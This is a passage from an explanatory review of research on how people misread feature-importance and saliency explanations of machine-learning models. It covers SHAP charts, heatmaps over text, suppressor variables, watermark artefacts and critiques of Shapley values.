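| After a test of eight predictions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

On average, the moderated group got 2.85 of the eight test questions right and the crowd workers 2.66, while random guessing would give 1.86. So people learned something, or at least guessed sensibly, but they could not predict the model well.

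Taking the test did not in itself lower either group's ratings. The moderated group became less confident when they had to write down how the model worked, as the theory predicts, and again when they saw their results. The crowd workers became significantly less confident only when they saw their results. They had spent under four minutes exploring the explanations, compared with almost ten for the moderated group, and may not have thought hard enough while writing to notice gaps in their understanding. Asking hurried users to explain the model to themselves may therefore do little to correct their overconfidence unless the interface also shows them where they were wrong.

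Chromik and colleagues attribute the falling ratings to the illusion of explanatory depth. This is plausible, but a poor test result would lower many people's confidence whatever they had been studying, and no comparison group took the test without SHAP. The crowd workers had already rated their understanding at 4.33 before they saw any explanation, so SHAP did not create most of their confidence. A person who knew which features mattered more than others could also honestly claim level 4 and still fail to predict the risk for a new borrower.

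Six participants thought aloud as they worked, and their comments suggest how the generalising went wrong. One decided that credit history affected the prediction independently of everything else, then loaded more requests and found a case that contradicted this. Another concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, and missed that another feature, such as gender, also affected the prediction. All six realised that features interacted, but they often misjudged how much.

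A global chart can also mislead because it shows averages. In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) examined a model of the same census incomes that Kaur and colleagues had used. Capital gain, the profit from selling assets, ranked third by the average size of its contributions, but it was among the three most important features for only 20 percent of people. Weekly working hours were in the top three for 34 percent, although their average contribution was little more than half as large. A few people with very large capital gains had raised that feature's average. The global chart would therefore be a poor guide to the model's predictions for most individuals.

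Chromik (2021), in *Making SHAP Rap*, tried showing both levels at once. The display put each loan's SHAP contributions next to box plots of how much the same feature values had contributed in other cases, marked unusual contributions, and added short written explanations. Of the 16 people who tried it, 11 thought they knew at least which features mattered more than others, but only six of those 11 then predicted the model's output better than chance. The trial was too small to show whether the display helped, and it had no comparison group, but it suggests that more context does not remove the problem.

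### Whether expertise protects

Experts make these mistakes too, including the data scientists who accepted the spike at age 38. On average, they found only 2.5 of the six problems that Kaur and colleagues had built into the task, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant admitted not fully understanding SHAP values but assumed that such a popular tool must show them for a reason.

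In the larger survey, each participant saw charts from either SHAP or a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature. Only 5.6 percent could accurately describe what the score axis of a local chart represented. Another 16.4 percent were partly right, and over half did not understand it at all. Many thought the scores were the model's predictions. People who saw the additive model's charts answered reading questions more accurately than those who saw SHAP's.

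In this survey, people who had worked with machine learning longer, or for whom it was a bigger part of the job, read the charts more accurately. Those with longer experience also had more doubts about whether the explanations and the model were reasonable, and were less willing to deploy the model. Kaur and colleagues describe the links between experience and doubt as strong, but the correlations were only −0.17 and −0.27, which is weak by most standards. Some experienced people used their intuition in place of the chart, including one participant with four years of experience who saw no sign of a problem in charts with scrambled feature names.

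Other studies suggest that expertise gives limited protection. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, participants with a background in science or engineering better understood what explanations showed, but they were not significantly better at understanding what the explanations left out. General education helped slightly with both. In the 2026 house-price experiments, people who knew more about AI did slightly worse. The users who tested the display in *FINCH* (2025) all had a lot of machine-learning experience, but all struggled with the part that showed how features interact. Three eventually felt they understood it.

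Explanations may mostly give practitioners confidence. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) analysed 3,735 interactions between people and AI systems in high-stakes settings and found that explanations based on Shapley values consistently made analysts more confident but did not improve their performance. The analysts' confidence was therefore not a good sign that an explanation had helped. The result does not show that they misread the explanations, because people can read a chart correctly and still find it useless for the decision at hand.

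Experts may become more careful when they see that a simple chart leaves something out. Okeson and colleagues showed seven machine-learning developers SHAP's usual ranking of features by average contribution, then added three rankings based on other statistics. The developers became less sure that they understood the model. Plots in the original notebook already showed how the contributions varied, but they hadn't made the developers as cautious as the conflicting rankings did. Several developers used the differences between rankings to decide what to investigate next, though they worried that comparing rankings would take too long in everyday work.

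### When such inferences are right

People who use what they already know to go beyond the chart are often right. Someone who knows that 726 square feet is small for a flat can reason that the small size lowers the price and that more space would raise it. They are combining the sign of the bar with their knowledge that the flat is smaller than average. This reasoning generally works if increasing a feature always moves the prediction in the same direction, independently of the other features.

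For a yes-or-no feature, the sign of the bar alone can be enough to show whether the feature raises or lowers the prediction. Suppose a lift adds $80,000 to the predicted price of a flat in a plain weighted-sum model, and half of all flats have one. A flat with a lift gets a bar of +$40,000, and a flat without one gets −$40,000. A reader who concludes from the positive bar that having a lift raises the predicted price is correct, though the full effect of $80,000 is twice the length of the bar.

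*InstaSHAP* (2025) offers a test of whether SHAP explanations suit a particular dataset. The analyst trains a generalised additive model on the same data as the more complicated model being explained. If the additive model easily matches the complicated model's accuracy, or easily learns to reproduce its predictions, the SHAP explanations can generally be trusted. Otherwise, interactions between features probably matter, and a few charts of individual predictions are a poor guide to how the model makes others. Reproducing the predictions is stronger evidence about a specific model than matching its accuracy, because equally accurate models can use different features.

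Passing this test does not make every inference safe. An additive model can still contain a curve that changes direction. For example, a small capital gain can lower the predicted chance of a high income compared with no gain. The test also doesn't show what causes the outcome. In the study by Kaur and colleagues, the additive model was right 90.7 percent of the time and the more complicated model 90.4 percent, so the census data would probably have passed. Seven of the 11 data scientists still accepted the planted spike at age 38.

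## Why conspicuous but irrelevant words and marks are judged important

A saliency map over text shows each word's importance by the strength of the colour behind it. In several experiments, however, people's ratings of a word's importance also depended on the word's length, its meaning and the words beside it.

### Rating words with random colours

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowd workers 150 short sentences from online reviews. The researchers presented the redness of each word as its influence on a model that decides whether a review is positive or negative. The workers rated from 1 to 7 how important they thought one randomly chosen word in each sentence was to the model. The researchers collected 7,500 ratings and dropped 58 because the word was extremely long or the answer took a minute or more.

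The researchers assigned each word a random colour intensity instead of using a model's scores. They drew new intensities for each worker, so one person might see "amazing" in deep red and another in pale pink. Over thousands of ratings, long words were no redder on average than short ones. If long words still received higher ratings, something other than the score had to be the cause.

Scores from a real model would have made this much harder to establish. A sentiment model often relies on words like "amazing", which people also notice, so a high rating could come from either the colour or the word. Random colours also include cases where the explanation makes no sense. An explanation should be able to convey those cases too, because a model can rely on a word for no good reason.

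The experiment could only test whether participants rated words of the same shade of red differently for reasons unrelated to the shade. It could not count mistakes, because no shade has a correct rating.

To do this, the researchers fitted a statistical model called a generalised additive mixed model. It treats each rating as the result of a hidden, continuous sense of importance:

hidden importance = f₁(colour) + f₂(word length) + f₃(sentence length) + … + adjustments for the person and the sentence

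Each f is a curve fitted to the data. If word length makes no difference, its curve is flat. The personal adjustments account for people who rate everything highly and people who respond to colour more strongly than others. Further terms let the effect of one influence depend on another. For example, word length may matter more at some colour intensities than at others.

The statistical model then divides the hidden scale into the seven possible answers. For example, values between 3.29 and 5.15 most often produce a rating of 4. In this experiment, a rise of about two units on the hidden scale raised a typical rating by one point.

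### What raised or lowered the ratings

Colour had by far the largest effect, so people were reading the display. Several other influences shifted their ratings as well:

- **Word length:** ratings rose up to about eight letters, then fell again.
- **Sentence length:** words in longer sentences received lower ratings.
- **Sentiment:** strongly positive and strongly negative words received higher ratings than words with little emotional content.
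- **Colour rank:** a word received a higher rating if its colour was among the strongest in its sentence, even after accounting for the shade itself.
- **Order:** ratings drifted upwards over the 150 sentences.

Capital letters, a word's position in the sentence and its grammatical role made no significant difference.

In a second experiment, 25 German speakers rated how important words in 150 German sentences were to a supposed fact-checking model. Word length, sentence length and order again affected the ratings, although the curve for word length levelled off at about 15 letters instead of falling after eight. Position, grammatical role and capital letters now affected the ratings too, but colour rank did not.

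A German word written entirely in capitals gained 1.91 units of hidden importance over a lower-case word. That is roughly one point on the seven-point scale, but the true gain could be anywhere from almost nothing to about two points. A capital first letter added 0.41 units, less than a third of a point. Schuff and colleagues suggest that this effect was easier to detect in German because German capitalises all nouns.

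The third experiment used real scores, calculated for a sentiment model with integrated gradients, a method that adds up the gradient along a path from a blank input to the actual text. Sixty new participants each saw 50 sentences as an ordinary heatmap, 50 as a heatmap with adjusted colours and 50 as a bar chart. With the ordinary heatmap, word length and colour rank still affected the ratings, and so did how common the word was. Sentence length and order had no significant effect, and sentiment narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). But the ordinary heatmaps received only about 3,000 ratings, fewer than half the number in the first experiment, so the analysis could have missed small effects.

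*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with 150 Wikipedia sentences, again for a fact-checking model. The study analysed ratings from 64 people who saw random scores and 36 who saw SHAP values for a real language model. The table shows which influences were significant in each of the five tests with ordinary heatmaps.

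| Influence on the rating | English reviews, random scores | German sentences, random scores | English reviews, integrated gradients | Wikipedia, random scores | Wikipedia, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Word length | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Order in the experiment | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Colour rank in the sentence | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
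| Grammatical role | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Sentence length | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Capital letters | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Sentiment | yes | not tested | no | not tested | not tested |
| Position in the sentence | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Word frequency | no | no | yes | no | no |

Apart from colour, only word length had an effect in every experiment. Jacovi and colleagues also list capital letters among the effects they reproduced with SHAP, but their statistics for that experiment show no significant effect (p = 0.71). Position and word frequency each had an effect in only one experiment. Those effects were too strong to dismiss easily as chance, so they may depend on the language or the task.

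### How neighbouring words change a rating

The 2023 experiments mainly tested whether the colour of one word affects how people judge the next. For example, in a sentence about a company headquartered in New York, "New" might be deep red and "York" paler. A reader who thinks of New York as one thing might judge "York" to be more important than its own colour indicates, because "New" is deep red.

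When Jacovi and colleagues used random scores, ratings of a moderately coloured word tended to move towards the colour of the word on its left if both belonged to the same phrase. Psychologists call this assimilation. A neighbour outside the phrase tended to have the opposite effect, called contrast, so a strongly coloured one made the word seem less important. The researchers counted two words as a phrase if they formed a grammatical unit and appeared together unusually often.

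With SHAP values, however, only the word on the right had a significant effect, and only within a phrase. It pulled the ratings of pale words towards its own colour and pushed those of moderately coloured words away from it. Jacovi and colleagues suspect this is because the SHAP values of adjacent words are related, unlike random scores.

The experiments therefore give good reason to think that neighbouring words matter, but no reliable way to predict how. Some effects were only just significant. Jacovi and colleagues describe their study as proof that the effects exist in one plausible setting, and they question whether text explanations should keep showing a separate score for each word.

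### Coloured area, shade and contrast

Schuff and colleagues propose that the ratings could be distorted by how people see the display, what they believe about the model, and what they learn as they go along.

Word length is the clearest case of a visual effect. A heatmap colours the space behind each word, so longer words have more colour behind them. The researchers used a typeface in which every letter has the same width, so the box behind "amazing" was three and a half times as long as the box behind "is" and would show far more red even if both words had the same score.

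The bar charts in the third experiment support this explanation, because their separate drawing area gave a long word no more space than a short one. The words and scores came from the same set, but the curve for word length was almost flat. But coloured area cannot be the whole explanation, because it would not make English ratings fall again after eight letters. Schuff and colleagues found that word length interacted with colour, word frequency and order, but they leave this fall partly unexplained.

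People might also give too much weight to large marks in saliency maps of photographs. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, asked 90 people whether such maps captured an object well. For each of 60 photographs, participants saw the same saliency map drawn with nine different settings and picked the versions they found acceptable. On average, they accepted 3.59 of the nine when the map covered more than the object, but only 2.41 when it covered too little, although they had been told that a good map should cover the object and mostly stay within it.

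This is weak evidence that people are drawn to large areas. Participants may have thought it worse to miss part of a dog than to include some grass. They also accepted fewer oversized maps when the display was a plain mask (2.63), which shows the whole area equally strongly, than when it was a heatmap (3.90) or contour lines (4.24). Apparently they tolerated the extra area more when they could see that its scores were low. Zhao and colleagues also asked only whether the map fitted the object, not how important any region was to the model.

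People tend to expect darker colours to mean larger amounts, even when the legend states the opposite. Kim, Chinni and colleagues (2026), in *Divided Attention Amplifies the Importance of Expectation-Aligned Visualization Design*, tested this by asking 167 people which side of a colour map showed more fictitious animal sightings. Darker meant more in half of the maps, and lighter meant more in the rest. People who could concentrate on the maps made about the same number of errors with both kinds. But among those who also had to watch incoming phone messages and "like" the ones about pets, the odds of a correct answer were about 1.7 times as high when darker meant more.

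Schuff and colleagues' white-to-red scale fits this expectation, so it probably helped their participants read the colours. Zhao and colleagues' heatmaps on photographs used the opposite order, from dark for low scores to bright yellow for high ones. A hurried reader might misread such a map. However, Kim and colleagues did not test saliency maps, and colours over a photograph may work differently from colours on a white page.

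Even with a suitable scale, people have trouble judging a shade by itself, so they compare it with the others in view. This would explain why colour rank mattered in three of the five tests. One participant counted four shades in "Absolutely amazing job!" and rated "Absolutely" 3 because it seemed to be the third darkest. Schuff and colleagues explain the effect of sentence length similarly. A longer sentence tends to contain a wider range of shades, and without a fixed example of the strongest possible red, people may hesitate to give very high ratings.

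Some participants also treated very pale words as if they had no colour. One gave a surname the lowest rating and wrote that the model "probably didn't even notice the last name". On the scale, a faint colour is only slightly different from no colour.

### Expecting the model to reason like a person

Sentiment does not change the size or shade of a coloured box, so its effect needs another explanation. Schuff and colleagues think that participants replaced the question of what had mattered to the model with an easier one, what would matter to them if they were judging the review. Participants' comments support this. One could not see why a full stop would be important and gave it a 3, despite noting that the AI had coloured it red.

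This is a form of belief bias, a term from research on reasoning for people's tendency to accept an argument if they find its conclusion believable, whether or not the conclusion follows. Readers of an explanation may likewise accept the parts that seem sensible and play down the rest. People who think the model has a humanlike mind may be especially likely to do this, because they assume it finds the same words meaningful.

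The grammatical effects in the German experiment fit this explanation too. Time expressions such as "today" and numbers such as "one" received some of the highest ratings relative to their colour. A person would check both when deciding whether a sentence is true.

These participants may have been responding reasonably. Random scores produce many absurd displays, in which a full stop is deep red and "amazing" is nearly white. People who see enough of these have good reason to suspect that the display is faulty, and so to give it less weight and rely more on what they already know. If this is what happened, the ratings reflect healthy scepticism, and the effects should shrink when the scores come from a real model.

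The objection could explain the effects of sentiment and grammatical role. It could also explain part of the effect of capital letters, since a capital often marks a name, and perhaps the effect of sentence length, since one word out of three plausibly matters more than one out of ten. The weaker evidence for sentiment with real scores also fits the objection, although that result came from the smaller test and only just missed significance.

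Knowledge of language explains the effect of word length much less well. Long words tend to carry more meaning than words like "of" and "is", so people might reasonably expect them to matter more. But the effect persisted with integrated gradients and SHAP, and it disappeared when people saw bars instead of coloured boxes, even though the change of display did not alter what they knew about the words. Knowledge of language also cannot explain why ratings rose during the first experiment, because each participant saw the sentences in a different random order.

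Some neighbour effects are easier to justify than others. A reader can reasonably suppose that a model treats "New York" as a unit, which would justify rating the two words somewhat alike. It is harder to justify rating a word lower because an unrelated word next to it is red.

Even reasonable scepticism does harm if it leads people to correct the explanation in their heads. For example, the newsgroup classifier relied on "Posting" and "Host", and a reader who thinks such words can't have mattered will discount the best evidence that the classifier is unsound. A sceptical reader would instead investigate whether the model or the explanation is wrong, since the importance score may also overstate an irrelevant feature's influence.

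### How ratings change with practice

The upward drift in ratings appeared in four of the five tests. Schuff and colleagues suggest that people first leave room at the top of the scale in case they see something more extreme later, then adjust once they know the range of colours. Ratings were still rising at the end of the English experiment but levelled off about halfway through the German one, perhaps because the German sentences were longer and people saw more coloured words in each.

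This could matter for anyone who checks a model by looking through examples. A reviewer who sees only ten explanations may still be rating everything cautiously, and two reviewers who see the same cases in a different order may disagree about which words matter most. The researchers left out a training phase to observe such changes.

It is less clear that the participants were learning to read the display better. There were no correct ratings to compare against, so higher ratings later on could mean improved judgement or just a change in how people used the seven-point scale.

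### Correcting the colours or replacing them with bars

If a statistical model can predict how people misperceive a word, a designer could adjust the colours in advance to compensate. Schuff and colleagues tried this with the statistical model from their first experiment. For each word they calculated

bias = predicted importance of the colour on this word − predicted importance of the same colour in a neutral context

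If the result is positive, the word will probably look too important, so the procedure makes it paler; if the result is negative, the procedure makes it redder. Changing one word also changes the colour rank of the others, so the procedure goes through the sentence many times in smaller and smaller steps. In one example, "many thanks 2scompany …", it made "thanks" paler and strengthened the colour of everything else, including the dots.

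In the researchers' published examples, the corrections removed between 63.5 and 100 percent of the predicted bias. These percentages come from the same statistical model that guided the corrections, so they don't show whether the method works on people, which the third experiment tested. The table lists the significant influences for each display, all with real scores.

| Influence on the rating | Ordinary heatmap | Corrected heatmap | Bar chart |
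|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | yes | yes | no |
| Sentence length | no | yes | no |
| Order in the experiment | no | no | yes |
| Colour rank or bar rank | yes | yes | yes |
| Sentiment | no | yes | no |
| Word frequency | yes | yes | yes |
| Capital letters | no | yes | no |
| Position in the sentence | no | no | yes |

Judging by this experiment, the correction is not a useful remedy. Word length still distorted the ratings, though in a different way, and the effects of sentence length, sentiment and capital letters became significant. The correction also raised ratings overall, especially for words with low scores. Order had no significant effect even with the ordinary heatmap, so there was little to correct, although Schuff and colleagues count the flat curve for order as a success.

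Even with better tuning, the correction can give two words with the same score different colours. A reader who compares them carefully, or checks them against a legend, will get the wrong answer. The correction also relies on average reactions, while people's beliefs about which words matter probably vary a good deal. Schuff and colleagues suggest that belief effects would need a correction fitted to each reader.

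Bar charts did better because they removed the effect of word length, the most consistent distortion. The researchers were surprised that bars did not also remove the effect of rank. Every bar had a visible top and bottom marking the ends of the scale, so people did not need to compare bars with one another, but apparently they still did. Order and position also had significant effects with bars, and the researchers found no significant difference between bars and the ordinary heatmap in the effect of order.

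People also gave lower ratings with bars than with the ordinary heatmap, by between a third and half a point. This may be related to the bias towards values inside a bar, which could lead readers to pull their estimates down into the bar and underestimate the score. But since there was no correct rating, the heatmap could equally have made the words look too important.

Readers may not welcome a change from background colours to bars. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025), five medical experts each classified 200 research articles with the help of a language model. The display showed the model's attention weights, which determine how much each word contributes at a given step of the model's calculation. Researchers dispute the value of these weights as explanations. On a five-point scale, the experts rated the helpfulness of bars under the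 words between 1.57 and 1.75, depending on the type of article, and that of background colours between about 2.1 and 2.6. They also reported more effort and frustration with bars.

Carvallo and colleagues asked only five experts how helpful the displays felt, and did not test whether people read them correctly. An abstract with a bar under every word is also much more crowded than a short review. Still, a designer who switches to bars to avoid the effect of word length may create a display that people find tiring and stop looking at. None of the highlights was popular, whereas the experts rated the model's stated probability above 4 whichever display came with it.

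### Heatmaps, bars and the feeling of predictability

The choice of display can also change how well people think they understand the model. *Perceived System Predictability* tested this in July 2026 with a simple sentiment classifier that adds up a positive or negative value for each word. This made the explanations accurate by construction, so faulty scores could not cause any difference between the displays. The classifier also made obvious mistakes, such as classing "Average food at best." as positive.

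Participants saw 20 restaurant reviews with the classifier's decisions, and half of the decisions were wrong. One group saw only the decisions, a second also saw a heatmap, and a third also saw a bar chart. Half of each group could also try out their own sentences, which made six conditions of 25 people each. Participants then predicted the classifier's decisions for new sentences and rated how predictable it seemed, using statements such as "There is a consistent pattern in the system's behavior."

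People who saw heatmaps rated the classifier as more predictable than those who saw bar charts, though both displays contained the same information. But the type of explanation had no significant effect on how many of the classifier's decisions people predicted correctly. The experiment could have missed a modest difference because the groups were so small. There may also have been little to learn from either display, because both showed how much a word mattered but not whether it counted as positive or negative. In "Average food at best.", a reader could see that "best" was important but had to guess which way the classifier had counted it.

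The experiment does not show whether heatmaps made people overconfident or bar charts made them too doubtful. People who saw heatmaps trusted the classifier less than those who saw bar charts or no explanation, despite their stronger feeling that it was predictable. In general, though, participants who found the classifier more predictable also trusted it more. The paper leaves this conflict for later research.

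Two further groups of 25 saw no explanations but used versions of the classifier with random noise added to the word values. They predicted its decisions less accurately but did not rate it as less predictable. In an earlier test with coloured shapes and meaningless class labels, ratings of predictability did depend on how consistent the system was and how many examples people had seen. The paper suggests that people reading restaurant reviews relied on their own sense of what was positive or negative, which they could not do with the shapes, and that this made an erratic classifier seem familiar.

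## When the score itself gives weight to an irrelevant feature

Someone can read a chart correctly and still be misled, because the importance score itself can be high for a feature that seems irrelevant. A feature may be irrelevant because the model does not use it, or because it carries no information about the outcome. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) warned that people often confuse the two, assuming that a feature the model relies on must be related to the outcome.

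### A useful feature that says nothing about the outcome

Suppose a model has to work out how much flour is in a bowl. The first feature is the weight of the full bowl, which is the flour (s) plus the bowl (n). The second is the weight of the empty bowl, n. The best model subtracts the second from the first:

s = (s + n) − n

The model's weights are 1 and −1, so the two features look equally important. But if people choose their bowls without considering how much flour they need, the weight of the empty bowl is unrelated to the amount of flour. The model uses it only to subtract the bowl's weight from the first measurement. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the same sum, with an abstract signal in place of the flour.

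SHAP also assigns importance to the empty bowl's weight. Suppose the average bowl weighs 300 grams and holds 500 grams of flour, and in one case the full bowl weighs 900 grams and the empty one 400. The model correctly predicts 500 grams of flour, the same as the base value. A version of SHAP that treats the features as independent gives the full bowl's weight +100 and the empty bowl's weight −100. A reader could conclude from the negative bar that heavy bowls tend to hold less flour, which is false.

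The two features are correlated because a heavier bowl raises both. Accounting for this shortens the bars but doesn't remove them. If the weights of flour and bowls follow normal distributions with the same spread, someone who knows only that the full bowl is 100 grams heavier than average should expect half of the excess to be flour, or 550 grams of flour in all. Learning the empty bowl's weight then lowers the estimate by 50 grams, but learning it first would not have changed the estimate. SHAP averages each feature's effect over both orders, so the empty bowl gets −25 and the full bowl +25.

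*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) says that many other methods also give weight to suppressors. It cites a proof by Kindermans and colleagues that, when a model is a plain weighted sum, the scores from gradients and some related methods reduce to the model's weights. In the flour model, those weights are 1 and −1.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) proposes calling a feature important only if it has a statistical association with the outcome. By that definition, the bar for the empty bowl is a false alarm. But Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, set out several definitions of relevance and argue that none is right for every purpose. The bowl's weight meets some of them and fails others:

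| What makes a feature relevant | Is the empty bowl's weight relevant? |
|---|---|
| The model's output changes with it | Yes |
| By itself, it gives information about the outcome | No |
| It adds information once the other features are known | Yes |
| The best possible predictions get worse without it | Yes |
| Changing it would change the outcome | No |

A long bar for the empty bowl is therefore correct for someone who wants to know what the model uses. But the chart does not distinguish a suppressor from a feature that is informative by itself, and the two can call for opposite responses. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts whether someone will reoffend and uses race only to remove its influence from the other features. A reader who sees a long bar for race may suspect discrimination and ask the developers to delete the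 feature, which could make the model less fair.

An analyst can often identify a suppressor by checking whether the feature is associated with the outcome on its own. Removing the highest-scoring features and measuring how much accuracy the model loses is a more common check, but it doesn't help here because removing a suppressor also makes the predictions worse.

### The watermark that every model seemed to use

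In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues found that a saliency map for a classifier of horses and cars highlighted a photographer's watermark. The watermark appeared more often with one class than the other, so the model could use it to tell them apart. The case became a prominent example of how saliency maps can expose a flawed model.

Clark and colleagues tested whether such a map depends on what the model has learned. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the collection. In the first, 80 percent of the dog pictures and 20 percent of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark over part of the image. In the second, half of the pictures of each animal had the watermark, so it carried no information about which animal was shown. The third had no watermarks. The researchers trained 25 image classifiers on each version and tested every classifier on all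 three.

The table shows how well the classifiers separated cats from dogs. Each number is the chance that a classifier rates a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Watermark in training | Tested with watermark linked to dogs | Tested with unrelated watermark | Tested without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked to dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
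| Unrelated to the animal | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

Only the classifiers in the first row had learned to use the watermark as a sign of a dog, and they did much worse when the watermark no longer indicated one. A good importance score should clearly distinguish them from the others.

The researchers scored importance with five popular methods: integrated gradients, a version of SHAP for neural networks, deconvolution, and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, the method behind the 2019 finding. For each picture, they divided the average importance of the watermark area by the average over the whole image. This ratio was around 2 when the watermark was present and around 1 when it was absent, regardless of which collection the classifier was trained on.

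The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45 to 67 percent of the variation in this ratio, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been linked to dogs or unrelated to the animal during training explained only 2 to 3 percent. Someone looking at the maps would probably have suspected all three kinds of classifier of using the watermark as a shortcut, but only one kind did.

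Clark and colleagues conclude that the scores mainly reflected how conspicuous the watermark was. The maps resembled the output of a simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the classifier at all. Novelty also raised the scores, since the watermark scored highest for the classifiers trained without watermarks.

Some of the importance assigned to the watermark may have been accurate. The classifiers trained without watermarks did slightly worse when watermarks appeared, so the watermark affected their output even though they had never learned to associate it with dogs. A score that measures what affects a model's output should include this effect.

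This explanation does not fit a further test, in which the researchers reversed the numbers that encode brightness, so that 1 meant darkest instead of brightest. The pictures stayed the same and the retrained classifiers performed about as well. Yet with three of the five methods, the watermark now generally lowered the importance of the area it covered. For integrated gradients, the formula suggests a reason:

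score of a pixel = (its value − its value in the blank input) × average gradient along the path

If the blank input is all zeros, a pixel with a value near zero gets almost no importance, whatever the classifier does with it. Bright pixels therefore tend to get more importance under the usual encoding, where higher values are brighter, and dark pixels tend to get more under the reversed encoding.

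In a second study, with animals and vehicles, four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in brightened pictures and less in darkened ones, again almost regardless of training. Clark and colleagues used only one common type of network and the methods' default settings, and they didn't check whether the cats and dogs scored higher than the watermark. But a watermark with twice the average importance is likely to catch a reader's attention.

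The same problem can make a model look better than it is. Brain lesions often stand out from the surrounding tissue on a scan, so a map may highlight the lesion because of its contrast. A doctor who sees the lesion highlighted, as expected, could take this as proof that the model has learned to recognise disease.

### When the deciding feature scores zero

SHAP can also give surprising results when the model is small enough to write out in full and the scores are calculated exactly. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compares Shapley values with a definition of relevance from logic. The definition uses sets of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take, and from which no feature can be dropped without losing this guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set and irrelevant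 otherwise.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with only two yes-or-no features. With the numbers rescaled, it could be a model that predicts monthly rents in dollars:

| | Balcony | No balcony |
|---|---|---|
| Rent fixed by law | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rent not fixed | 1,100 | 700 |

If all four kinds of flat are equally common, the base value is 950. Take a flat with a fixed rent and a balcony. Its predicted rent is 1,000, and the fact that the rent is fixed guarantees this. The balcony is logically irrelevant, because removing it would change nothing. SHAP considers both orders of revealing the features:

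- **Fixed rent:** revealed first, it raises the expected rent from 950 to 1,000; revealed second, it lowers it from 1,050 to 1,000. The average of +50 and −50 is 0.
- **Balcony:** revealed first, it raises the expected rent from 950 to 1,050; revealed second, it changes nothing. The average of +100 and 0 is +50.

The chart would show a bar of +50 for the balcony and no bar for the rule that determines the rent. A tenant who read it correctly could reasonably think the balcony costs them 50 dollars a month.

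The score depends on predictions for flats unlike this one. *Explainability is Not a Game* (2024) shows how large the effect can be, using two models that predict how many extracurricular activities a student will take up. Both always predict one activity for honours students, and they differ only in their predictions for arts students outside the honours programme. For the same honours student in science, honours status gets a score of zero in one model and the highest score in the other.

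The article also examined every possible yes-or-no function of four yes-or-no features, except the two that give the same answer for every input. The most common kind of mismatch between Shapley values and logical relevance occurred in more than 99 percent of them. A complete reversal, in which every relevant feature scores zero and every irrelevant one gets a nonzero score, never occurred. Mismatches are therefore common among these functions, but few of the functions resemble a model that anyone would train.

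A defender of SHAP can reply that it divides up the difference between this flat's rent and the average, while the logical definition identifies what guarantees the rent. The balcony is also irrelevant only for flats with a fixed rent, since the model uses it for others. More generally, Raskutti and colleagues write that the meaning of a Shapley value depends on the quantity it divides. They add that a feature with a value of zero may still have contributed, because positive and negative contributions can cancel out, as they do for the fixed rent.

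The critics have moved some way towards this view. *The Explanation Game* (2025) keeps the Shapley value and attributes the flaws solely to the quantity that SHAP divides. It replaces that quantity, the expected prediction, with a value that is 1 if the known features guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. For the flat, the fixed rent then scores 1 and the balcony 0.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the five top-ranked features under the two kinds of score on 11 datasets. On a scale from 0 to 1, average agreement ranged from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for a small dataset about iris flowers, so their description of the results as showing essentially no correlation is too strong. Low agreement also doesn't show which score is better. The tenant can't learn from the new scores why the rent is 50 dollars above average, or whether a feature raised or lowered it.

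The reply shows that the balcony's bar is correct by SHAP's own definition, but the bar will still mislead readers who draw conclusions about what would happen if a feature changed, as most participants did in the house-price experiments.

### Informative words that look like mistakes

Readers can also make the opposite error and reject a feature that the model is right to use. In reviews of car products, for example, the word "fit" predicts a negative opinion. Buyers expect a part to fit, so they mostly mention it when it doesn't. "Problems" predicts a positive opinion because people write phrases like "no more problems".

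Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, tested whether an added explanation helps people understand words that a classifier relies on for unintuitive reasons. They trained a simple classifier on 200,000 Amazon reviews in each of five product categories and picked out such words. Each of 300 participants judged four of them. For each word, they decided whether it pointed to a positive or negative review, described situations in which people would use it that way, and said whether the system should treat it as strong evidence.

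One group of 50 had no help. The other five groups, also of 50, saw one or two of the following:

- a pie chart showing how many reviews with the word were positive and negative
- 25 positive and 25 negative reviews containing the word
- typical phrases containing the word, grouped by sentiment

Without help, people got the sentiment right half the time. They both got the sentiment right and accepted the word as strong evidence in only a quarter of their answers. Guessing would produce the same results.

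The pie chart improved both results, but it did not help people describe valid situations, and they did not find the system more understandable or trustworthy. They had accepted the association without knowing the reason for it. The example reviews helped people describe valid situations but did not significantly improve their judgements of sentiment. The typical phrases helped people do both.

Combining the pie chart with either reviews or phrases gave the best results overall. People given two kinds of help judged the words more accurately, found the system easier to understand and trusted it more. Pairing phrases with the pie chart also helped people describe valid situations. One participant reasoned that "people don't tend to be happy if something just works", which is much the same reason "fit" is a bad sign.

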